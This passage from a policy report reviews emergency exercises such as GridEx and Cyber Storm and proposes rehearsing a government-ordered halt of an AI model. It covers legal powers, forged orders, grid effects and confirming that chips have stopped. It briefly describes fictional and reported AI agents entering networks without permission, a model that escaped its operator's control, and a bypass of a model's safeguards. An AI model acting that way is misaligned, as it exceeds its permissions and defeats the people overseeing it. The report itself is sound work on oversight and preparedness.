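Many organisers use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which has five labels.

| Label | Who may see the document |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people in the meeting or conversation |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | A wider community, such as the electricity industry, but not the public |
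| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force. People follow them mainly because those who don't may not receive the next document. *GridEx IV Update* (Lawrence, 2018), a briefing for state regulators by the E-ISAC's director at the time, has one slide marked GREEN, and anyone can now read that slide on the National Security Archive's website.

Classification is much stricter. Officials can go to prison for disclosing classified information, and company staff without a security clearance cannot read it. These restrictions protect intelligence sources, but they can keep a warning from the engineers who need it. After the second Cyber Storm in 2008, participants asked for better rules on handling classified information so that they could share the important parts, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

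A 2002 US law protects information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily submit to the Department of Homeland Security. Suppose a water company reports that its backup pumps would fail in a long blackout. If the company asks for protection and the information qualifies, journalists cannot get the submission through a freedom of information request, and people suing the company generally cannot use it in court. An inspector who finds the faulty pumps independently can still act, because the law protects only the submission and not the underlying fact.

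A different law shields companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a hostile server. It was due to expire in December 2026, and utilities joined other industries in asking Congress to renew it (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The law covers threat data, not exercise findings, so its expiry would not directly expose a company's after-action report, but it could make company lawyers more cautious about sharing either.

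The most detailed findings usually stay in companies' own reports, which they rarely have to publish. Minnkota's 80 handwritten cards from GridEx VIII, for example, were for its own planners. A developer that learned during an exercise that it could not stop every copy of a model would also have strong reasons to keep that private. If it did tell the government, lawyers could dispute whether the 2002 law applied, because a flaw in stopping a model might not count as information about the security of critical infrastructure.

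### What each series publishes

| Series | What the organisers publish | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| GridEx | A report on each edition, with recommendations from the distributed play and the executive tabletop | How individual utilities performed |
| Cyber Storm | An after-action report, labelled CLEAR for the 2024 edition | How individual companies performed; the classified companion exercise |
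| Locked Shields | Participation, themes and the leading teams | Most scores and the recent scoring weights |
| SIMEX | A report on the sector's performance in 2018; short announcements of later editions | Lessons for individual firms; findings from the 2024 shutdown and restart |

Cyber Storm's reports are the most useful of these to an outsider because CISA includes failures by federal agencies, such as the shortage of staff in 2024. Locked Shields' organisers score nearly everything, so their measurements are far more precise, but they publish very few of them.

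### Counting the players in GridEx VII

The distributed play in GridEx VII took place inside hundreds of offices and control rooms, so the E-ISAC could not watch it and relied on a survey afterwards. Of the 252 organisations, 82 answered. Even if all 82 had reported that their plans worked well, that would have covered only about a third of the participants. The others may have been too busy to reply, or may have barely played and had little to report.

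The same survey produced the headline number of players. NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*, a press release, gives "more than 15,000 participants". Sythe (2024), in *GridEx VII Lessons Learned Report*, a presentation by the exercise's manager, also lists 15,000 as though someone had counted them. In fact, 70 organisations reported how many people had played, and the average was about 61. NERC applied this average to everyone:

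Estimated players = 252 × 61 = 15,372

This assumes that the 182 organisations that gave no figure had teams of the same average size. Suppose they fielded half as many people:

Estimated players = (70 × 61) + (182 × 30.5) = 4,270 + 5,551 = 9,821

The total falls by more than a third. The original estimate is probably too high, because an organisation that assigns a large team is more likely to have someone free to fill in the survey. A single large team can also distort the average. If one of the 70 organisations had 1,000 players, it alone would account for 3,600 of the estimated total.

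The figure of 252 also has a weakness, because RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* describes it as the number of organisations that registered. A utility that registered and then dropped out would have inflated the player count by 61.

According to RTO Insider, individual participation grew in 2023 even though fewer organisations took part. Lawrence gave 6,500 participants from 452 organisations for GridEx IV in 2017, or about 14 per organisation. If both sources are right, the average team more than quadrupled in size in six years. Small utilities did drop out, which would raise the average, but a change in how NERC counted players could also explain much of the increase. The figure of 28,000 for GridEx VIII is uncertain for the same reason, unless NERC counted players directly, which it could do by asking each organisation for a headcount before registration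 closed.

### Secrecy and disclosure

The best argument for secrecy is that players will admit more. This matters especially in GridEx because NERC both runs the exercise and enforces the industry's security standards, so a utility that describes a missed step could be confessing to a violation. According to Lawrence's briefing, the planners of GridEx IV dealt with this by allowing "no compliance-related participation" from the regional bodies that help NERC enforce its standards, although those bodies could still play. State utility regulators could also attend, but not in a regulatory role.

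Secrecy also keeps attackers from getting a list of weaknesses, although this argument is much stronger for some findings than for others. An attacker would gain little from learning that the industry has no satellite phone directory, but far more from learning which building carries the reliability coordinators' hotline.

Publishing findings lets outsiders check whether the people responsible have fixed the problems. Without them, voters could not tell whether a minister who says the country has rehearsed an AI halt is describing a success or a failure. Publication also helps other industries. A hospital group that never attends GridEx could still learn from the utilities whose staff did not know how to use their satellite phones.

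Organisers could delay publication until they have had time to make repairs. The US law on grid security emergencies already lets the government withhold sensitive information about the electricity system from the public for up to five years before it has to renew the restriction. Five years is too long for an exercise report, since two more editions of GridEx would take place in that time. A one-year delay would allow many simple repairs and still leave planners time to use the findings in the next edition.

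Releasing only some of the findings is quicker. According to SANS, a training company, MITRE presented unclassified findings from its classified 2024 exercise to security specialists. This is much better than publishing nothing, but readers cannot tell whether the omitted findings include the most serious problems.

A list of past recommendations, with the person responsible for each and its current status, would probably offer the best balance. It would show whether the organisers were acting on the findings without describing every weakness in detail. Manny Cancel of the E-ISAC said after GridEx VII that "we have no use" for lessons "if we don't put them into practice", Daily Energy Insider reported. By November 2025, APPA could point to two recommendations the organisers had carried out, but both were about widening participation in GridEx itself, and neither shows that the grid would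 recover faster from an attack.

### Audits of corrective actions

The first Cyber Storm, held in 2006, has an unusually complete public record of its follow-up. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drew up 66 activities to address the exercise's findings, such as meetings with other governments and changes to operating procedures. GAO asked for evidence that DHS had carried them out. By June 2008, more than two years after the exercise, GAO had confirmed 42. DHS said it had finished one more but could not prove it. Another 16 were under way, and 7 were still planned. DHS had set completion dates for the 7 planned activities but not for the 16 under way.

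The second Cyber Storm exercise had already taken place by then, and many of the same problems had come back. GAO recommended that DHS finish the work before the third exercise. According to GAO, DHS did so and had shown by September 2010 that all 66 activities were complete.

The audit result was good, but players were still confused about the coordination groups in 2016 and 2020. DHS could complete an activity by holding a meeting, but this did not guarantee that officials would know what to do in the next crisis. New staff and agencies also replaced some of the people who had learned the original lessons. An audit of completed tasks is useful evidence of effort, but someone still has to test whether the tasks solved the problem.

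The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has had similar difficulties with real disasters. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) found that FEMA had completed reviews of only 29% of disasters from 2017 to 2019 and had no formal way to track whether anyone had fixed the problems. FEMA introduced deadlines for reviews in January 2022 and a tracking system that June, and GAO has since marked all four of its recommendations as carried out.

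### National Level Exercise 2026

FEMA also runs the National Level Exercise, a catastrophe rehearsal held every two years with thousands of participants. The 2026 edition began in April and will end in 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), updated on 21 July, the exercise simulates damage to infrastructure from cyberattacks that a terrorist organisation helped to carry out. Those taking part include the state of Colorado and the Edison Electric Institute. The 2020 edition also focused on cyber security, but FEMA cancelled most of it because of the pandemic.

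FEMA does not publish the results of these exercises. No one is required to coordinate them with large exercises at other agencies, such as the Energy Department and the health department, or to combine the findings. A utility could therefore report the same problem in two exercises without either organiser learning that the other had heard it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could fund improvements and require better coordination, reports after each exercise, and a common way of tracking the results.

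The Congressional Research Service cites GAO's 2020 audit as a reason to worry that lessons from National Level Exercises may be lost. The worry is plausible, but the audit's 29% figure refers to real disasters, and GAO describes FEMA's new tracking system as a record of findings from major declared disasters. It is unclear whether FEMA also uses the system for exercises. For an AI halt, the most important missing information would probably concern several agencies at once, such as who could confirm that a cloud company had complied, so separate private reports would be a poor way to find it.

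### Satisfaction, skill and changed plans

Participants usually like exercises. In the GridEx IV survey, 97% of respondents said the exercise had met their expectations well or very well. Such feedback is useful to organisers who want people to return, but players may enjoy an exercise that taught them little or dislike one that exposed their mistakes.

Tests of knowledge and skill provide better evidence. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* summarises several studies that found benefits for health workers, including better teamwork, knowledge and confidence. In one study, researchers tested participants before and after training, used a checklist to observe them during a disaster exercise, interviewed them, and concluded that they had become better prepared. Such a study can show that people learned something, but it needs a comparison group to show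 that they learned more than they would have from reading the emergency plan for the same amount of time.

*Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) identified 140 papers and reviewed 14 in detail. Most of the exercises they described followed a fixed sequence of events, and most did not systematically collect data on what trainees had learned. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* concludes that more research is needed to know whether the methods observers use to judge exercises are effective.

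Exercises often lead organisations to change their plans. For example, many participants in the second Cyber Storm updated their contact lists. Security Magazine credits GridEx and the industry's later work with stronger procedures for crisis communications, but does not measure the improvement. A new procedure helps only if people follow it in an emergency, and the recurring communications failures in GridEx suggest that some participants did not know their procedures well.

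After hackers broke into a federal agency through unpatched mapping software, CISA found that the agency's response plan was out of date and untested. This delayed help from outside specialists, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*. An exercise would probably have revealed that the plan was out of date, but the agency would still have had to rewrite it.

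### Whether real responses improve

The hardest question to answer is whether taking part in an exercise improves how people respond to a real emergency. Large emergencies are rare, and no two are the same. By the time one happens, many of the people who took part may have left.

Local health services had held exercises in the two months before the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, which gave researchers an unusual chance to study their effect on a real response. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* examined that effect using numerical data and interviews. Responders said they had fixed several simple problems before the attack. One said this left staff free on the night to concentrate on supplying blood to patients, and agreed when the interviewer suggested that the changes had saved lives.

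This is some of the best direct evidence that exercises can help, partly because the researchers knew of no other major preparedness work in the interval. But it relies heavily on participants' judgement, and nobody can observe how the same hospitals would have coped without the exercises. The timing was also exceptionally favourable, whereas companies might have to carry out an AI halt two years after rehearsing it.

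The same attack shows what happens when an organisation finds a problem and does not fix it. In a 2016 exercise, the police officer in charge of the initial response had too much to do and failed to keep the other emergency services properly informed. The public inquiry found that the police still had not solved this problem when the bombing happened a year later. The officer on duty that night again could not keep up, and fire crews reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion.

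Hurricane Katrina is a similar cautionary case. In July 2004, officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane, Pam, flooding New Orleans. When Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, some of the follow-up work had stalled for lack of money. Much of the disaster matched the exercise scenario, and parts of the unfinished plan were useful, but many people still waited days for rescue.

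Researchers can measure the effects of training more convincingly when the emergency is common. In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol began yearly training for births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. Injuries to babies in such births fell from 30 of 324 (9.3%) before the training to 6 of 262 (2.3%) afterwards. Other improvements in care could explain part of the fall, but this is much stronger evidence than a survey showing that midwives were satisfied with the training. The staff practised a specific task, and the hospital had enough real cases to compare results.

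Organisers can count attempts at the smaller tasks a response depends on, such as reaching a company's duty manager or confirming that a machine has stopped. National cyber crises are too rare to count in the hundreds, and AI halts are rarer still.

### Agreeing what counts as success

Such counts are meaningful only if participants agree on what to count. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (October 2026), Kathy Hsu called for joint exercises with shared criteria. She noted that one team may consider a test successful when it detects an attack, while another also requires investigating and containing it. Two companies could then report the same pass rate even though only one had stopped the attacker.

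In Hsu's example, an attacker uses a stolen password to reach a system that supports an essential service. An analyst notices but does not know who can approve disabling the account, and the warning to the government lacks the technical evidence that officials need. Hsu would record how long each decision took, whether the response stopped the attacker, what happened to the service, and whether partners received usable evidence. She would make someone responsible for correcting each problem, then have the teams repeat the relevant test. As she points out, completing a repair does not show that the defence has improved. GAO's record of Cyber Storm supports this point. Hsu also recommends two categories of commercial security testing, but organisers could use her criteria without buying either.

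If organisers announce shared criteria too precisely, teams may practise for the test, as some do for the scoring in Locked Shields. If a low score can lead to a penalty, companies may choose easier tests or stay away. Organisers could reduce these problems by publishing only industry-wide results and changing the details of each test.

GridEx would need at least one task that was the same for every utility, because each currently adapts the injects to its own network. The E-ISAC could then test whether its shortened exercise kits work. Suppose 200 small utilities ask for a kit. The E-ISAC gives kits to 100 of them, chosen at random, and asks the others to wait six months. Just before the second group starts, the E-ISAC calls all 200 without warning on a backup channel and asks them to confirm an emergency order. If 80 utilities in the first group confirm the order correctly within 15 minutes,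 compared with 60 in the second, the kit probably helped with that task. Calling the first group again a year later would show how much of the improvement lasted.

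## Adding an emergency AI halt to an existing exercise

Past exercises have covered most parts of an AI halt. Utility executives have discussed emergency orders, British banks have rehearsed a total shutdown and restart, and RAND's players have debated what to do about dangerous AI agents. Nobody appears to have combined these parts, so the design proposed here is untested. It would add a two-day AI track and a small live test to a future Cyber Storm. The planners would first have to solve a legal problem, because the script needs an official with the authority to order the halt.

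### Who could order a halt today

No US law appears to give any official a general power to stop an AI model. A developer can switch off its own model, and a cloud company can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms. If they refuse, officials have to adapt a law written for something else.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

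About two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

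The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

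This is the closest real precedent for a halt, and good evidence that a developer can withdraw a model within hours. But only one company had to act, and it complied. The letter also restricted who could use the models without ordering them shut down, so American employees could presumably have kept using them. Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A halt order should therefore specify which employees may still work on the model, and for what purpose.

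Export controls are also a weak legal basis. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its use against an AI model unprecedented. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and a blog essay in the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that they covered this case. Export controls are a poor fit for a model that endangers everyone, because a developer that could verify its users' nationality could keep serving Americans.

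*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be to ask a court for an order. Planners could have a retired judge hear such a request during the exercise, which would show how much evidence the government needed and how long the hearing took.

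### What the pending bills would change

In July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". These incidents include loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

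After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's operating records and its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It would also have to notify users and confirm that it had obeyed, and the government would verify compliance through an audit or inspection. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. These steps would give observers most of the agreed standard they need to score a halt.

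An exercise could expose some gaps in the bill. An incident must already have occurred, so a warning of future harm might not be enough. Incidents during structured testing do not count, and all four of Anthropic's 2026 intrusions took place during tests. Lawyers might argue that a test with an accidental internet connection was not the "controlled environment" the bill describes. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model.

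The penalty for disobeying a halt order could be too small. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a maximum of $20 million a day. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to give up its main product.

Three broader proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government review of new models before release but bars officials from making it mandatory, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Such a review would not help officials stop a model already in use.

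In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also require secure channels for sending the shutdown order, regular exercises and a review before a data centre could restart (UK Parliament, 2026, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). The government rejected the idea in September, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*).

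The British government has proposed a different power, which Martin (2026) describes in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. Ministers could order companies in critical sectors to restrict, disable or remove a supplier's products. Such an order could remove a model from British hospitals and power companies, but it would not stop the model from running elsewhere.

An American exercise should make players look for a power under existing law to order the halt. If they find none by a set time, the controllers can record the failure and supply a fictional law modelled on the AI Kill Switch Act, so that everyone else can practise carrying out the order.

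### Choosing the host

| Host | Players it already attracts | Planning time | Fit with an AI halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx IX, 2027 | More than 370 organisations in 2025, mainly from the power industry | Most of a year for one utility | Strong on electricity demand and emergency orders, but AI developers have little reason to attend |
| Next Cyber Storm, nominally 2028 | About 2,000 people from many sectors; four large cloud companies in 2024 | About 18 months | Covers many services that use AI, and CISA would issue orders under the pending bill |
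| A SIMEX-type exercise, nominally 2028 | 50 regulated firms in 2022, plus the British financial authorities | Not public | Strong on restarting services, but limited to finance, with few published findings |

Cyber Storm is the best exercise for rehearsing a halt because a halt would affect many industries at once, and the exercise's players already include cloud companies and their customers. CISA's role is also instructive because its powers are so limited. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, notes that CISA lacks clear authority even to direct other parts of the government in a crisis.

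The main drawback is that the next edition will not take place until 2028 if the series keeps to its two-year interval, and the models and the law will probably have changed by then. CISA has also lost many staff. GridEx IX comes sooner, and it may attract more data-centre companies because NERC is preparing to register large computing sites and apply its reliability standards to them. It would be well suited to testing how a halt affects electricity demand, but not whether a hospital could work without AI.

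An AI emergency could also distract players from what the host wants to test. For example, CISA might spend a year recruiting food companies and then find that everyone is discussing a dangerous model. The AI track should therefore be optional and have its own controllers and its own players from each agency. If 40 organisations joined and received five injects each, the track would add 200 injects to the roughly 2,650 that CISA scripted in 2022, an increase of about 8%. This is manageable, but the extra injects would be harder to write than most, so the track should also have its own planners. The head of the control cell should be able to pause the track if it disrupts the main exercise.

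### Recruiting the players

Colgan and colleagues list who would have to act as a response escalates, starting with the developer and the business using the model, then cloud companies, data-centre operators, network companies and finally electricity suppliers. A manageable AI track could have 5 AI developers, 4 cloud companies, 6 data-centre operators and 25 heavy users of AI. The users should include hospitals, banks, utilities, security companies and a few software suppliers that build products on other companies' models. The host would supply the federal agencies and a grid operator.

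The exercise would test whether officials can decide to halt a model when the evidence is incomplete, whether a genuine order reaches the right companies, and whether anyone can prove that the model has stopped. It would also test whether essential services can cope without the model and how officials would allow it to be restarted.

Companies might decline to join. A developer has little to gain from showing the government how to switch off its product, and its lawyers may worry about what employees admit. There is some evidence that companies are interested. OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia took part in CISA's 2024 tabletop exercise, and Curi reported that companies are planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. But both activities threaten their business much less than rehearsing a shutdown of their own products would.

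The organisers could make it easier for developers to join by using a fictional company in the scenario and publishing only combined results. They could also promise not to use what players said for enforcement, as the planners of GridEx IV did in effect by excluding compliance work. The best inducement may be the chance to help write a procedure that participants might later have to follow. If a leading developer still stayed away, controllers could play its part, but the after-action report should not present their guesses as evidence of what the company would do.

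### Two days of play

The story concerns Alder, a fictional developer. Its model runs in its own data centres and at two cloud companies, and businesses use it as an agent in their computer systems. Some of these agents enter networks without permission, much as Anthropic's models did in 2026.

Before the exercise starts, the planners toss a coin to decide whether the model caused the intrusions by itself or a criminal directed it through stolen accounts. The injects are identical in both versions until the players have decided what to do, so the players are less likely to order a halt just because they know the exercise is about one. If they decide against a halt, the controllers record the decision and then announce a halt order anyway, so that the other players can continue.

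| Time | Inject | Response to look for | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | **Ambiguous warning.** Two customers report that Alder's agents have entered systems without permission | Alder alerts CISA and preserves its records | Anthropic's 2026 incidents; the Institute for Security and Technology's scenario |
| 10:30 | **Conflicting evidence.** Alder blames stolen accounts, but an outside evaluator blames the model | Officials say what evidence would settle the question and consider temporary limits | The dispute over Fable 5 |
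| 12:00 | **Decision.** Agents enter a water company's network | Officials choose whether to wait, restrict the model or halt it, and name their legal power | RAND's discussions; no public exercise has reported a halt decision |
| 13:30 | **Order.** Companies receive a genuine order to stop Alder's model and a forged order to stop a rival's | They verify both and obey only the genuine one | The June 2026 letter; template orders suggested at GridEx IV |
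| 14:30 | **Confirmation.** One cloud company finds a customer missing from its list | It corrects the list and gives a time for each confirmed stop | None found in an exercise; the pending bill would require confirmation |
| 15:30 | **Electricity.** A grid operator asks how quickly demand will fall at a group of data centres | The companies and the operator agree on a schedule | Virginia in 2024; NERC's 2026 guidance |
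| Day 2, 09:00 | **Loss of services.** Five days into the halt, hospitals and banks report growing backlogs | They protect their most urgent work and request specific help | AI Interrupted |
| 10:30 | **Request from defenders.** A security company asks to use Alder's model against a new attack | Officials offer an alternative or decide on a supervised exception | RAND's players raised the need; no test found |
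| 12:00 | **Public explanation.** A rumour spreads that the government is banning all AI | Officials and companies issue an agreed statement within an hour | SIMEX 2018 |
| 14:00 | **Staged restart.** Alder says it has fixed the problem | Officials decide who will check this and which users return first | The partial return of Mythos 5; financial reconnection plans |

The halt scenario jumps ahead five days overnight, as GridEx VII jumped ahead a week. The host exercise's main scenario would have to make the same jump, or players taking part in both would be working from two different dates.

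Players are likely to disagree over the warning, because people mean different things by "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, warn that this could lead to false alarms and missed early signs. The paper classifies events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. Players could rate the Alder incident on both scales at 09:30 and again at noon. If agencies disagree about how much harm has been done, they need better information about the victims. If they disagree only about whether Alder can contain the problem, they need to question its engineers.

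Officials should also have options between doing nothing and shutting everything down. The AI Kill Switch Act lists several milder measures, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities and moving users to an earlier version. In the Alder case, officials might first stop the model from acting in customers' systems while still letting people ask it questions. This would disrupt most users very little and be easy to reverse if a criminal turned out to be responsible.

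The strongest reason to limit a halt is that defenders may lose AI tools they rely on. For example, according to CSIS, Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered more than 150 companies and the US government access to its Mythos model to find weaknesses in their own systems. An order to halt such a model should identify replacements that defenders can use immediately and specify who can approve an exception.

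An exception is risky if the halted model is the one causing the harm. The security company could instead use an earlier version, or another developer's model. Controllers should make the replacement noticeably slower in the exercise, because a perfect substitute would hide what officials give up by halting the model. Officials may have to accept weaker cyber defences for a few days to stop a greater harm.

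The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory kill switch would cause disaster. The exercise tests one real danger, a forged halt order. If several companies obey the forgery, the government should fix how it authenticates orders before it builds a faster way to send them.

### Stopping data centres without disturbing the grid

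On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip six times in under 90 seconds. Protective equipment switched data centres to backup power, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than most nuclear reactors produce, left the grid almost at once. According to NERC's January 2025 review, the grid remained stable, but operators had to bring the voltage back down.

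Losing demand can be as hard for a grid to handle as losing a power station. Generators are then producing more electricity than is being used, so frequency rises across the grid. Voltage also rises near the data centres, because less power is flowing through the lines. Voltage that is too high can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect.

An AI halt could have the same effect without any fault on the grid. Chips use much less electricity within seconds of finishing their work, so stopping a model at several neighbouring sites could remove a large amount of demand. The companies could reduce the drop by giving the machines other work.

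Suppose the affected sites use 1,500 megawatts to run the model, and the grid operator wants demand to fall by no more than 50 megawatts a minute. The companies could stop the model immediately but keep the chips busy with harmless calculations, then reduce those calculations over 30 minutes to give the grid time to adjust. If officials wanted the machines themselves switched off immediately, the grid operator would need as much warning as possible.

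NERC has become much more concerned about such drops since 2024. In May 2026 it issued its third-ever alert of the most serious kind, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), advises planners to find out how quickly each data centre's demand can rise and fall, and to study what would happen if several sites reduced demand together, including by choice. It also advises grid operators to set up direct communications with the sites and give them instructions when necessary.

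Power companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but the alert does not require them to follow the advice. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) set December as the target for adopting a binding standard, which would also need approval from the federal energy regulator. According to the update, large drops in demand can happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

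Before an emergency, halt planners should agree with grid operators on a schedule for shutting machines down. It should also cover the restart, since thousands of machines returning at once could cause a sudden shortage of power.

### Measuring the halt

The control cell can keep a true list of the chips running Alder's imaginary model and give each company only the incomplete records it might really have. Companies would use their normal procedures to find the chips, and inspectors would check some of the chips reported as stopped. The results in this table are invented.

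| Measure | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | From the first report to CISA until officials order or reject a halt | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Organisations reached | Those that correctly repeat the genuine order within an hour, divided by all those on the contact list | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| Forged orders obeyed | Developers and cloud companies that act on the forgery | 2 of 9 |
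| Computing confirmed stopped | Chips that inspectors confirm have stopped running the model, divided by all the chips on the true list | 14,000 of 21,000, or 67% |
| Time to reach minimum service | From the order until an essential service can handle its most urgent work | 5 hours for the typical hospital |
| Time to restore | From permission to restart until a service works normally and has cleared its backlog | 6 days, estimated by players |

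The figure for how much computing has stopped is the most important check on whether the halt worked, and also the easiest to overstate. In the example, the companies believe that 20,000 chips run the model and report that they have stopped 18,500, or about 93%. But one customer's 1,000 chips are missing from their records, so the true total is 21,000. Inspectors have confirmed only 14,000 stops, or two-thirds of that total. A minister who heard the 93% figure might tell the public that the danger was almost over.

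These measures would make it harder to mistake completed paperwork for success. The organisers should set a passing result for each measure before the exercise and publish any that the players miss. They should report the measures separately, because in a combined score a quick decision could offset a halt that left many machines running. A quick decision may also be wrong. Running the exercise once, with the version chosen by a coin toss, is not enough to judge how well officials tell a dangerous model from a stolen account. Several groups could play the first three injects separately, some with each version, and compare their choices.

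Good results could create false confidence if everyone had prepared for the same script. To check for this, organisers could repeat the halt order a few months later, without warning and at an inconvenient hour, using a different imaginary model and a different missing customer. If companies that reached 95% in the exercise managed only 60% in the repeat, their first result would reflect their preparation for the event more than their readiness.

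### A few hours without AI

The distributed play would not show whether people can work without AI, so volunteer organizations should also switch it off in one function for a few hours. A bank might choose its internal document search, and a utility might choose its help desk for routine billing questions. Nobody should start with emergency care or safety monitoring. Each manager should be able to restore the service immediately, and affected customers should know about the test in advance.

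Suppose a company has ten similar customer-service teams and chooses five at random to work without AI for four hours. If those teams answer 240 enquiries and the other five answer 400, they are working at 60% of the normal rate. The company should also compare mistakes, because staff may keep up their speed by checking less carefully. If anything else stops working, the company has found a dependency it had missed.

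Russia's cutoff in Dagestan is the closest precedent for the live part of the exercise. Relying on volunteers is fairer, but it would probably make the results too favourable, since the companies most dependent on AI might be afraid to take part. A few hours would also be too short to show the effects of tiredness and growing backlogs.

A developer could run its own live test at one data centre by stopping an old model that customers no longer use. Inspectors would record how long the developer took to find every machine running the model and prove that each had stopped. Testing the effect on the power grid would be riskier, but NERC already advises power companies to test new data centres at full load and at no load where possible. Such a test could include a halt, before any customers depended on the site and after the grid operator had warned its neighbours.

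### Running a separate exercise

A separate exercise could take place much sooner. Kick's estimate of one to two months to plan a tabletop means officials, developers and cloud companies could discuss an order in early 2027. No other scenario would compete for their attention, and a small private meeting might produce franker answers about contracts and technical limits. An exercise every two years would also hardly give developers the regular practice that Somani and colleagues recommend.

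Hospitals, banks and water companies would be much harder to recruit for a separate exercise, because an AI halt is only one of many emergencies they have to prepare for. Some might attend an online discussion like the Global Resilience Federation's AI Interrupted, but few would assign a whole team for two days. A separate exercise would also lack the competing cyberattack that makes the request from defenders difficult.

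The best plan is to do both, starting with the separate tabletop. Cyber Command used the same order in 2016, when it discussed law and policy several months before Cyber Guard. The tabletop would cover the first five injects and produce a draft order, a contact list and a procedure for confirming that a model had stopped. In 2027, GridEx IX could test the schedule for reducing electricity demand, and Cyber Storm could then rehearse the whole halt with the organisations that would lose service. If CISA could not find the staff to host Cyber Storm in 2028, the developers and cloud companies should rehearse their part anyway, because they would have to act first.
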